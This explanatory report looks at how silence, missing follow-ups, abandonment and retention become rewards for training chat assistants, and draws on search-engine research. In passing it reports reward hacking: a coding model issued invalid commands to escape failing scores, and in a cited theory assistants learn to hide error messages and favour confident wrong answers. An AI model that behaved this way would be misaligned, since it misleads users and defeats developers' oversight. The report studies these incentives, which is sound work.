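# What conversation-ending and no-follow-up signals reward when used to train assistants

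## What are these signals, and how do they become a reward?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write answers word by word. An assistant's developer has a log of what each person asked, what the assistant answered, and what the person did next. Some developers use part of this log to train later versions. To do that, they need a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and the obvious person to judge an answer is the one who asked the question.

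*Explicit feedback* is a judgement that users give on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, an emoji reaction or a survey answer. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that a developer reads as a judgement although the user gave none, such as leaving, asking again or coming back the next day. Silence after an answer is also implicit feedback. A developer can treat it as approval and train on it, but a wrong answer that sounds complete may leave the user just as silent as a right one.

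Researchers on search engines and recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or product to show) make the same distinction. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) summarises the usual contrast: explicit feedback takes effort from the user and can express liking or dislike, while researchers typically count implicit feedback as positive only. The distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest, because some users now deliberately change their behaviour to steer what a platform recommends.

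### Why developers want feedback that nobody gave

Users rarely give explicit feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from Google's internal coding assistant. The logs covered 372 engineers and about 6,300 conversations. Of roughly 36,000 turns, the engineers rated about 200, or 0.6%, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training a chatbot at Meta on heart-emoji reactions, which users left on only about 0.1% of messages. They classify hearts as implicit signals, though a user has to choose to leave one.

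Each of those 6,300 Google conversations ended with an answer that got no reply, so the logs contain about thirty unanswered responses for every thumb rating. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, give two reasons for using such behaviour: ordinary users are the best guide to future users, and collecting their behaviour costs the developer nothing extra. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, make a similar case about Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, and add that the signal is noisy.

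Users also react in words, and these reactions are mostly negative. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found about fifteen negative reactions for every positive one in a different collection, of a million chats. Their explanation is that correcting an assistant may get the user a better answer, while thanking it gets the user nothing.

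If users complain fairly often but almost never give praise, the lack of a complaint can seem like a sign of approval. Much of the case for rewarding silence depends on that inference. It works for users who would have complained about a bad answer, but users who don't notice an error won't complain about it.

### What each signal could mean

A *no-follow-up signal* is a label that counts an answer as good because the user sent nothing more about it within a set time. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to imitate human users, observe in *Flipping the Dialogue* that people typically leave without explicit feedback and that an ending often means the conversation has reached its natural end. A user who stops may have what she needed, but she may also have lost patience, been interrupted, or believed something false. One pattern in the Google logs favours the first explanation.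 Conversations in which engineers sounded unhappy ran to about ten turns, compared with six for happy ones and four for neutral ones, so frustrated people seem to keep typing. But that comparison leaves out the one-third of conversations in which the user sent only one message, because Nam and colleagues had no second message whose tone they could measure.

A *rephrase* is a new message or query that asks for the same thing in other words (search researchers call it reformulation). Don-Yehiya and colleagues class it as negative feedback. In 223 conversations, they manually identified 101 pieces of feedback, 37 of which were rephrases. The absence of a rephrase is weaker evidence than its presence, because a user who doesn't ask again may be satisfied or may have given up and taken the question elsewhere.

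Closing the chat or telling a voice assistant to stop happens at a specific moment, so it is easier to log than silence. *Abandonment* means leaving without clicking, replying or asking again. Researchers call it "good" when the user got what she needed and "bad" when she gave up. Park and colleagues list abandonment among the signs of a dissatisfied Alexa user, along with cancelling a request and talking over the device. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view. The company cares whether you leave "having done what you came for", and regards less time in the product as often a sign that the product worked.

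Another signal is *retention*, which measures whether a user comes back to the product after a given number of days. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. It defines retention as the share of users who chat on a particular day after their first conversation, usually the thirtieth. Han and colleagues instead count anyone active between days 8 and 14. A return suggests that the product was worth coming back to, but the user may also have returned out of habit, or because yesterday's answer didn't solve the problem. A user who stays away may have been disappointed, or may have solved the problem for good.

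Retention is also hard to train on because it is measured for a person over a stretch of days, so a developer has to work out which of perhaps dozens of answers led the user to return. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model than reactions to a single message. In the Google logs, the tone of an engineer's messages in one four-week period had a weak but detectable correlation (0.15) with whether that engineer returned in the next.

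All of these signals depend on what the user believed about the answer. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, which they consider a basic problem for any evaluation built on feedback. Kongsilp (2026) argues more generally in *Learning through Discernment* that a reaction carries no information the user did not have.

### From chat log to reward

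The conversion starts with the log. For each answer the developer stores the conversation up to that point, the answer itself and whatever followed.

Next the developer chooses a time window, which is how long a user must stay silent before the silence is recorded. For billing purposes, Intercom waits 24 hours before it treats a silent customer's case with its service agent Fin as solved, which it calls an "assumed resolution". Training can move much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor turns programmers' behaviour into rewards for its coding model, Composer, and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor tracks, among other things, whether the model's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up, and this feedback usually arrives within an hour. A 24-hour silence rule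 would suit this schedule badly, because four newer versions could be out before the label existed.

Once the window closes, each answer gets a label. The simplest labels are 1 for good and 0 for bad. Peng and colleagues use four levels, from outright rejection to stated satisfaction, and drop answers whose follow-up remains unclear.

A real user can't react to every draft that a model produces in training, so the developer trains a second model to predict the reaction. This *reward model* takes a conversation and a candidate answer and returns a score. In the four-level scheme, it estimates the probability that the user's reaction would rank above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 would give 2.6 out of 4. The reward model learns to favor whichever features of the text tend to come before a good label. It can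 learn to favor true answers, but only to the extent that they got better labels than false ones.

The scores then shape what users see, in one of two ways. In best-of-several selection, the assistant drafts several answers to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest scorer. Irvine and colleagues used four drafts in their first experiments, and Pang and colleagues used twenty. The assistant itself doesn't change, but the behaviour users see can shift a good deal. Suppose an assistant states its answer flatly in one draft out of five and adds a caveat in the rest, and the reward model always scores the flat version higher. With four drafts, there is a 59% chance that at least one is flat. With twenty, the chance is 99%, so users would almost never see the caveat, although the assistant still writes it in four drafts out of five.

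In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many rounds, the assistant moves towards whatever earns the highest average score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe maximizing this average as the standard objective, and note that developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Han and colleagues combined the two methods by having the model draft four answers, picking the best and training the model on it.

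Either way, training pushes the assistant to raise the score, which it may be able to do without giving better answers. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve what the reward was meant to measure. For example, Cursor's team at first discarded any attempt in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so those attempts earned neither reward nor penalty. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by scoring invalid commands as failures.

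### One chat under three rules

Everything above depends on the label, and developers disagree about what label silence should get. An invented chat makes the disagreement concrete.

A user asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula that counts the orders in a column above 100 euros. The assistant gives her a formula that adds up those orders instead. Two minutes later, she rephrases her request, saying she wants the number of orders, not the total. The assistant gives her a counting formula and assures her that the result is exact. She sends nothing more that day or the next. The second formula is also wrong, because it includes orders of exactly 100 euros.

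| Rule | Adding formula (user rephrased) | Counting formula (user fell silent) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence is good | 0 | 1 |
| Silence is bad | 1 | 0 |
| Silence is unknown | 0 | no label |

"Silence is good" is the natural rule for a product that people use to get something done. She asked again after getting the adding formula, so it had failed, and she stopped after getting the counting formula, which presumably worked.

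The rule that silence is bad comes from chatbots built for company. Pang and colleagues tested a version in which an answer gets 1 if the user replies and 0 if the user quits, reasoning that people continue conversations they enjoy. Irvine and colleagues used the same rule in its simplest form. The rule gives an absurd result for a spreadsheet question, because a formula that makes the user repeat her question earns the full reward.

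A developer who treats silence as unknown learns only from users who react. In Kongsilp's experiments with simulated users, a small separate model read the user's request and next move, then returned one of four scores or "null". It returned null when the user stayed silent or left without a word, and the assistant learned nothing from those cases.

Wang and colleagues supply the algebra behind this caution, with copying an answer as their example of a signal. Write $Y^*$ for whether the user liked the answer (1 or 0), $T$ for whether she is disposed to act on her opinion, and $Y$ for whether the log shows a copy. Then

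$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

and a zero in the log can come from either factor. Suppose that 80 answers in 100 please their users and that one pleased user in ten copies the text. The log shows 8 copies and 92 blanks, and 72 of those 92 blanks hide a pleased user. The disposition to act also varies with the task: people copy a useful factual answer into a document, but rarely copy a line of small talk, however much they liked it. So a developer can't correct for the blanks with one fixed percentage.

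A developer who leaves silence unlabelled learns nothing from chats that end after a single exchange, because they contain no user reaction. Of the million chats that Don-Yehiya and colleagues processed, only about 334,000 went further. A model can also learn to exploit the cases its developers leave out, as Cursor's broken commands show.

No rule in the table involves checking the formula. Both formulas were wrong, and under "silence is good" the assistant gets a reward for the one whose fault was harder to see. It wrote that second answer as a *confident closure*, an answer presented as final, with no stated doubt and no invitation to check it or ask more. In a *hedged answer*, which states its uncertainty or says what should be checked, the assistant might have added that the formula includes orders of exactly 100 euros and asked whether she wanted those. That would have been more accurate,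 but it would also have given her a reason to write back, so a developer who rewards silence may score it lower.

The central question about these signals is whether rewarding silence favours confident closure over accuracy. The answer depends heavily on the *detection rate*, the share of wrong answers that users notice are wrong before they leave. If users notice half of the wrong answers and report half of those they notice, three quarters of the wrong answers end in silence. Each of these is an *invisible failure*, a conversation in which the assistant failed and the user gave no overt sign of it. The "silence is good" rule gives each one the same reward as a correct answer.

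## In theory, when does rewarding silence favour a confident wrong answer?

Under the "silence is good" rule, silence earns 1 and a follow-up earns 0. Correct answers will usually earn more than wrong ones, but how much more depends on what users notice and what they do about it. A small model with four numbers illustrates this. Both the model and its figures were invented for this report.

- $p$ is accuracy, the share of the assistant's answers that are correct.
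- $f$ is the chance that a user who sees no error follows up anyway, because she has a doubt or wants to take the next step.
- $d$ is the detection rate for wrong answers.
- $g$ is the chance that a user who has noticed an error leaves silently.

A correct answer has no error to notice, so it ends in silence with probability $1-f$. A wrong answer can end in silence in two ways. The user may miss the error and have nothing else to ask, or she may see it and leave without complaining. The average rewards are therefore

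$$\text{correct: } 1-f \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } (1-d)(1-f)+dg$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the premium for being correct:

$$(1-f)-\big[(1-d)(1-f)+dg\big]=d\,(1-f-g)$$

The premium is proportional to the detection rate, $d$. If users can't tell that an answer is wrong, $d$ is zero, and a false answer earns the same reward as a true one. That could easily happen when a user asks for the date of an obscure treaty because she doesn't know it.

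The premium turns negative when $g$ exceeds $1-f$. For example, suppose a student working through algebra problems asks about the next problem 70% of the time after a correct explanation, so a correct answer earns only 0.30. When she spots an error, she gives up without replying 40% of the time. If she spots half of the errors and treats the rest as correct answers, a wrong answer earns 0.35 on average, and training pushes the assistant towards being wrong. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which infers users' preferences from their chat histories, also allows for the possibility that a follow-up may advance the task and have nothing to do with a fault in the last answer.

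### A confident answer against a hedged one

Now compare two styles of answer to the same set of questions.

| Style | $p$ | $f$ | $d$ | $g$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.870 |
| Hedged | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.685 |

The hedged style is more accurate here because it claims less. As in the spreadsheet example, a caveat also prompts follow-ups, which raises $f$, and shows the user where to look for a mistake, which raises $d$.

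A correct confident answer earns 0.90 and a wrong one earns 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, so confident answers average 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.87. A correct hedged answer earns 0.70 and a wrong one earns 0.55, for an average of 0.685.

So a confident wrong answer gets a higher reward (0.80) than a hedged correct one (0.70), and even an assistant that was always confidently wrong would outscore the hedged assistant. In general, a confident wrong answer beats a hedged correct one whenever hedging raises the follow-up rate by more than being correct lowers it for confident answers. Here, hedging raises the rate by 20 percentage points, while being correct lowers it by only 10.

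The confident style still wins if everyone who notices an error reports it. With $g$ set to zero, it earns 0.846 and the hedged style earns 0.665. The confident style's reward falls as users catch more of its errors, but the hedged style only pulls ahead once they catch about 87% of them. With $g$ left at 0.40, the hedged style never pulls ahead, because the confident style earns 0.75 even if users catch every error.

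The 87% figure also somewhat favours the hedged style, because it assumes that users keep missing half of the hedged errors. If users were equally good at catching errors in both styles, the confident style would stay ahead at every detection rate below 100%, and at 100% the two would tie at 0.63. Even if users caught every error and always complained, this label would not favour the more accurate style, because every follow-up counts against an answer, including those unrelated to errors.

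### When the signal does track accuracy

Between two answers in the same style, with the same $f$, $d$ and $g$, the label favours accuracy as long as users catch some errors and $g$ stays below $1-f$, but the incentive is weak. With the confident style's figures, raising accuracy by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the average reward, and cutting follow-ups by one percentage point adds about 0.009. An assistant can probably cut follow-ups that much by deleting a caveat, while it may need to know more to raise its accuracy.

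Changing the assumptions shows what has to hold before the more accurate style wins.

| What changes | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.870 | 0.685 |
| Users report every error they notice ($g=0$) | 0.846 | 0.665 |
| The hedge draws no extra follow-ups ($f=0.10$ for both) | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| As above, but the hedge raises $d$ to 0.70 | 0.870 | 0.865 |
| Users catch and report nearly all errors ($d=0.95$, $g=0.05$ for both), and the hedge draws fewer follow-ups ($f=0.20$) | 0.658 | 0.729 |

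With equal follow-up rates, the hedged style scores higher by only 0.005, and it scores lower again if the hedge helps users catch 70% of its errors instead of 50%. Because the label penalises errors only when users notice them, an answer that makes its own errors easier to find is penalised more often.

The last row, the favourable case, resembles a request for code that the user runs immediately and that visibly crashes if it is wrong. The signal tracks accuracy fairly well there, but not under all conditions. If the hedge drew follow-ups 30% of the time, as it did at the start, it would score lower than the confident answer, 0.638 to 0.658.

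The model makes the simplifying assumptions that users who miss an error follow up at the same rate as users who received a correct answer, and that every error is equally serious. It also uses one value of $f$ for each style, ignoring the differences between tasks that Wang and colleagues point out.

### Clarifying questions, "I don't know" and very long answers

A clarifying question will almost always score badly under this rule because the user has to reply to benefit from it. If nine in ten users reply, the question earns 0.10 on average, all of it from users who left without answering.

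The penalty for asking a clarifying question depends on where the developer attaches the label. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings and the assistant picks one at random. The user knows what she meant, so assume she catches a misreading 90% of the time, with $f$ and $g$ as in the confident style. Guessing then earns 0.675 on average, nearly seven times as much as asking. If the developer instead gave the question credit for the answer that followed, and that answer was right 95% of the time, asking would earn about 0.88, more than guessing.

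Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect a similar flaw in ordinary training data. They argue that paid raters, who compare possible next replies without seeing where each would lead, may favour a complete but presumptuous answer over a question. They instead had simulated users answer the question first, then preferred whichever reply led more of those users to the answer they wanted. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. Across three small language models, this raised F1, a measure of how well the system's answers matched the expected ones, by 4–5% over standard training. The method requires knowing whether the final answer was correct, which a developer who only logs silence doesn't know.

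Questions lengthen a conversation, so a developer can reasonably penalise them. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole dialogues and subtracts a penalty for each turn. The model K2-Think V2 worked out what the user wanted fairly often, but got a strongly negative score because it took too many turns. A no-follow-up label also penalises excessive questions, but it penalises useful ones just as much.

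The comparison is less clear for "I don't know", which contains no error and so earns $1-f$. If 60% of users try again, it earns 0.40. It would match the confident style's 0.87 only if 87% of users left without replying. That could happen if people saw no point in trying again, and the developer would then be rewarding the assistant for driving them away.

Some evidence shows how users feel about refusals, though it measures satisfaction rather than silence. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of correct answers, fabricated answers and, in most conditions, refusals. Participants rated the fabricated answers as less accurate than the correct ones but still found them more satisfying than refusals. An unexplained refusal scored about 1.2 out of 5. Adding a reason raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no significant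 difference when they were frequent. Refusals also did not lead participants to consider the system's other answers more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

An exhaustive answer does well for the opposite reason. Suppose the assistant adds every related point the user might ask about, and follow-ups fall from 10% to 3%. With the other confident figures unchanged, the reward rises from 0.87 to about 0.94. Even if the extra claims lower accuracy from 70% to 60%, the reward is still 0.92. The label also doesn't measure the time the user spent reading.

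### Training on what the evaluator can see

The closest published theory is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's comparisons of an AI system's outputs. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the human sees only part of what the system did.

In their setup, $s$ is everything that happened, $G(s)$ is its true value to the human, and $O(s)$ is the part she sees. She forms a belief $B$ about what really happened and judges each outcome by its expected value under that belief. When she compares two, she usually picks the one she values more, and picks it more reliably the larger the gap. The standard training algorithm wrongly assumes that she saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons, and with observations that are a fixed function of what happened,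 it learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\,\mid\,O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

up to an added constant. This is how good the outcome looks to the human, and training selects the behaviour that maximises it.

Their main theorem compares a behaviour that is optimal only in appearance with one that is optimal only in truth. Relative to the second, the first must show at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the human overestimates the results by more on average, and the behaviour scores better on appearance. In *overjustification*, she underestimates the results by less, but their true value is lower.

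Two toy examples involve an assistant that installs software while the human reads only a log. In the first, the assistant can suppress error messages. If a package is missing from the log, it could mean that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or that the assistant never tried to install it. If the human gives too little weight to the first possibility, the assistant learns to hide errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message, but the assistant can switch on a long report that the human would rather not read. If she is too suspicious of an empty log, the assistant learns to produce the report. In simulations, the assistant's behaviour switched at exactly the predicted level of suspicion in the first example, and in all but four cases in the second.

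A confident wrong answer resembles deceptive inflation, because a user who can't check the answer values it as though it were probably right. The exhaustive answer looks more like overjustification, because it takes up the user's time to prevent doubts. This second parallel is loose, because overjustification requires the human's judgement to become more accurate in at least one respect, and a long answer full of unnoticed errors doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

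The theorem doesn't transfer directly to chat logs. Lang and colleagues set aside the case in which the AI system tells the human how things turned out, but chat assistants often tell people things they can't see for themselves. They also assume a human who is trying to judge and who computes expected values, which they concede is unrealistic, and a user who closes a browser tab may not be judging anything.

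Silence is in one respect a worse signal than an evaluator's feedback. In the RLHF theory, an evaluator who sees everything supplies enough information to recover the true values, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. An evaluator who sees only part of what happens can also give correct feedback, if they know exactly how the system behaves and reason perfectly about it. But in the four-number model, even when users detected every error and always complained, the two styles only drew level, because $f$ need not be related to quality.

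Later work extends the theory. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies it to AI agents whose evaluators don't have time to review everything the agent did. *RLHS* (2025) examines the timing of feedback. A user who rates a consultation as soon as it ends is rating how she expects things to go, so training can reward a chatbot for making her too optimistic. A no-follow-up label has the same weakness if the follow-up window closes before the user acts on the advice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests that, in some cases, developers should show the reward model only what the human saw. That would help less with an ordinary chat answer, where the reward model and the user already read the same text and the user doesn't know whether it is true.

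### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study a different judge, the automated test. They call a grader binary if it scores every response 1 or 0 and always gives 0 to an abstention such as "I don't know". They prove that abstaining never maximises a model's expected score under any binary grader, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because an abstention always earns 0 while at least one answer has some chance of earning 1.

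Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used binary grading, so the proof applies to most of them. Such tests also give no credit for expressing doubt or asking what the user meant. As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With $t=0.75$, a mistake loses 3 points, so answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

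The 2026 version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment on 4,326 factual questions. Four models answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four but also lowered their accuracy scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the researchers deducted a point for each error, the same change raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who chose models by accuracy alone would have rejected the more cautious version.

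An exam gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero, but rewarding silence can give "I don't know" the lower score. With the figures above, a confident wrong answer scores 0.80 and "I don't know" scores 0.40, so an assistant does better by giving an answer it knows is false than by admitting ignorance. If users caught 95% of errors and let only 5% of those pass without comment, a wrong answer would score about 0.09. The assistant would then gain by guessing only when it was more than about 38% sure. That threshold is low, but whether to guess would at least depend on the assistant's confidence.

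Kalai and colleagues prove a result about tests, not users. Their grader has the right answer, so a wrong answer never earns a point and the detection rate doesn't matter. They also sort responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining, which they acknowledge is too simple for an answer that commits to something while flagging a doubt. Their result explains why tests discourage abstention. The four-number model can explain why rewarding silence might also discourage it, but only with the further assumption that users miss errors.

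### A correct answer also ends the conversation

The main objection is that people stop asking when they have what they need. OpenAI relies on this idea when it treats less time in ChatGPT as a possible sign of success, and the model allows for it. Within either style in the worked example, a correct answer receives more reward than a wrong one. Nahar and colleagues also found that people were most satisfied with correct answers, scoring them about three quarters of a point out of five higher than fabricated ones. If satisfied people stop asking, their silence is some evidence that the answer was correct.

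The effect of rewarding silence depends on how often wrong answers also end in silence. In the worked example, 90% of correct confident answers and 80% of wrong ones do. The 80% figure is invented, but it may be plausible. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) classed 79% of the failures it found in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations as invisible, though not all invisible failures end in silence, since a user can also keep chatting without showing that anything went wrong.

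A gap of ten points would be easy to measure with a few thousand answers if the developer knew which ones were correct. The reward model has to infer correctness from the text. If it can't distinguish true answers from false ones, it gives both the same score and the premium disappears, however observant the users were. It would still learn that caveats lead to follow-ups, because it can recognise a caveat from the wording alone.

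A more capable reward model might detect errors that users miss, but it wouldn't necessarily score them lower. It is trained to predict whether users go quiet, and they go quiet as often after an error they don't notice as after a correct answer. The better it predicts their behaviour, the closer its scores for the two will be.

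## What did search engines learn from users who left without clicking or searching again?

Search engineers had to interpret what it meant when users left without clicking or searching again long before anyone trained a chat assistant. For years they treated a click on a result as approval and leaving without one, known as abandonment, as failure. This rule suited a page of ten links because the answer was nearly always on another site, which users could reach only by clicking.

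By the late 2000s, search engines were showing weather forecasts, share prices and phone numbers on the results page, along with better extracts from the linked sites. Users could therefore read the answer and leave without clicking. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called this "good abandonment" in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* and tried to estimate how common it was.

### Splitting good abandonment from bad

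The three Google researchers took 3,600 abandoned queries from one week of the company's logs in autumn 2008. The queries came from phones and PCs in the United States, China and Japan. A query counted as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours.

The researchers could not tell from the logs what users wanted or whether they got it, so they relied on their own judgement. They began with the query alone and asked whether an ideal results page could have answered it. A currency conversion passed, but a search for free ringtones did not, because the user presumably wanted a download. The table gives the share of abandoned queries that passed, including some that the researchers marked "maybe".

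| Country | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper bounds, because an ideal page could answer many queries that Google's real page did not. For example, someone who searched for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport got a page with no fare on it. The researchers also looked at the real pages and judged that Google had clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the passing mobile queries and 56% of the passing PC queries.

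Li and colleagues concluded that it was a mistake to treat all abandonment as negative, but their results don't support treating it all as positive either. On PCs, 68% to 81% of the abandoned queries were ones they thought no results page could satisfy.

They admitted that such judgements can be wrong. One of them was watching a basketball team called IUPUI play, so he searched for "iupui" on his phone, read the university's full name on the results page and stopped there. Their scheme would have classed the query as an attempt to reach the university's website, and so as a bad abandonment. They were also judging whether a page displayed the information the user seemed to want, not whether that information was right.

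Diriye, White and colleagues (2012), in *Leaving So Soon?*, asked users why they abandoned searches, both in a survey about past searches and at the moment of abandonment. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction. If phone calls interrupt good and bad searches equally often, they add noise to a label based on silence without favouring either kind, which makes the difference between them harder to detect.

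Diriye and colleagues also trained software to predict why a user left, using cursor movements, scrolling and the rest of the search session. *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014) added the user's earlier abandonments as evidence. By then, researchers were using other data to explain a user's silence and no longer judged the search by silence alone.

### What a second query reveals

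A user who searches again leaves more evidence. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013), a Microsoft study, proposed counting users as dissatisfied with the results of a query if they entered a similar one within five minutes. In the basic version, two queries are similar if the words they share make up at least 35% of the longer query.

A click can be misleading even when the user stays on the page. In one of their examples, a user searched for "greenfield, mn accident", clicked a result and spent 36 seconds there. Researchers commonly treated any visit of more than 30 seconds as a success, but this user then searched for "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota". The page described an accident in 2010, and the user was probably looking for one from the day before. This user knew enough to recognise the wrong accident. Someone who knew only that there had been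 an accident in Greenfield might have read the same page and left satisfied.

The rule can also treat satisfied users as dissatisfied. A person who looks up the heights of several celebrities sends similar queries in quick succession but may be happy with every answer. Hassan and colleagues therefore built a fuller version that compares phrases as well as words, so that it rates "weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" as less similar. It identified rephrases correctly 87% of the time, compared with 77% for the basic version.

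They then tested how well different signals predicted satisfaction, using about 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries. At least three annotators reviewed each session and judged whether the first query had satisfied the user.

| What counts as a satisfied user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clicked a result | 39% |
| Clicked and stayed at least 30 seconds | 56% |
| Clicked and stayed at least 50 seconds | 61% |
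| Did not rephrase | 79% |
| Classifier trained on clicks and rephrasing | 84% |

The 79% combines two very different rates. When the software detected a rephrase, the annotators agreed in 98% of cases that the user was dissatisfied, but when it detected none, they judged the user satisfied in only 65% of cases.

That second figure depends on the mix of queries. The published error rates imply that only about 37% of the queries in the test had satisfied their users. If 80% had, the same error rates would mean that about 92% of queries with no detected rephrase had satisfied their users. So a developer with a good product could get a label that is mostly right, but it would still count nearly a third of the failures as successes, because the software found no rephrase for that share of unsatisfying queries.

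The test also left out users who didn't search again, because every pair needed a second query. In Microsoft's logs, a third of queries had none. A separate set of 7,628 search tasks partly fills this gap, because the searchers rated each task when they finished. They rated 90% of the one-query tasks as successful, compared with 71% of the five-query tasks. But of the 1,025 failed tasks with five queries or fewer, 521 ended after a single query. A rule that rewarded the lack of a second query would have counted about half of these failures as successes.

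A long search did not always mean the user was struggling. In successful tasks, people often searched for a new term they had found on a page they read, while in failed tasks they tended to slightly reword the same query.

### Telling good from bad on a phone

Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, looked for evidence of satisfaction in how people handled the results page. They gave 60 participants five tasks, such as converting a measurement or finding a favourite celebrity's hair colour, and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, counting 4 and 5 as satisfied. The researchers recorded how participants swiped and how long each part of the page stayed on the screen, then trained a classifier on the 461 abandoned queries with complete data.

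They compared it with what they called an "optimistic" rule, which counted an abandonment as good if the user neither clicked nor rephrased. This is close to a no-follow-up signal. The rule was right 61% of the time, and only 45% of the queries it counted as good had satisfied the participant. Calling every abandoned query a failure was right more often, at 68%. Gestures alone gave 70% accuracy, information about the query and session gave 73%, and the two together gave 75%.

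The optimistic rule did this badly even though the labels probably helped it. Participants rated whole tasks, so the researchers had to divide each rating among several queries. In a satisfying task, they labelled the last query a success and every earlier one a failure. This method assumes that a repeated query means dissatisfaction. On a second set of about 3,500 queries from a digital assistant's logs, which crowd workers judged from screenshots, the optimistic rule was right 53% of the time and the combined classifier 68%.

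Individual gestures only weakly predicted satisfaction. People who swiped more were slightly less satisfied, and people who spent longer on an answer relative to its size were slightly more satisfied. Total time on the page did not predict satisfaction. The strongest single signal in the participants' data was still whether they rephrased their query, which had a correlation of −0.35 with satisfaction.

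Williams and colleagues could have reached 78% by also using the contents of the page, such as whether it displayed a weather box. They left these features out because a search engine optimised for predicted satisfaction would have much more control over the page's contents than over a user's swipes. If weather boxes tend to accompany satisfied users, the search engine may learn to put them at the top whatever the query.

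This precaution is hard to copy in chat training because the assistant writes the text that the reward model scores. A confident tone could play the same role as the weather box.

Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, moved the idea from labelled samples to a live product. They trained a metric to recognise good abandonment from viewport data, which records the parts of the page visible on the screen. They evaluated it on traffic from millions of users in an A/B experiment, which randomly divides users between two versions of a product. Including good abandonment significantly changed how the overall success metric performed. They wanted to measure a search engine's success more fairly, which is a less demanding use than supplying a reward for every answer.

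### The bug that made Bing look better

Microsoft had also seen that rewarding more user activity can favor worse search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a bug in a Bing experiment that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search more often to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant beside such bad results.

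Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so on short-term numbers the bug looked like a success. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if those numbers were a good guide, the team should have made the results worse on purpose. To find a better measure, they split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

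A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an experiment, the team learns nothing from the number of users, because the experiment's design determines how many people see each version.

Queries per session is the factor closest to a no-follow-up signal, and Kohavi and colleagues found it ambiguous. It can rise because users need more attempts to finish a task, or fall because they are giving up. They advised minimising it only if users complete their tasks. A developer who rewards an assistant when users don't follow up is in effect minimising the same quantity without checking that they completed their tasks.

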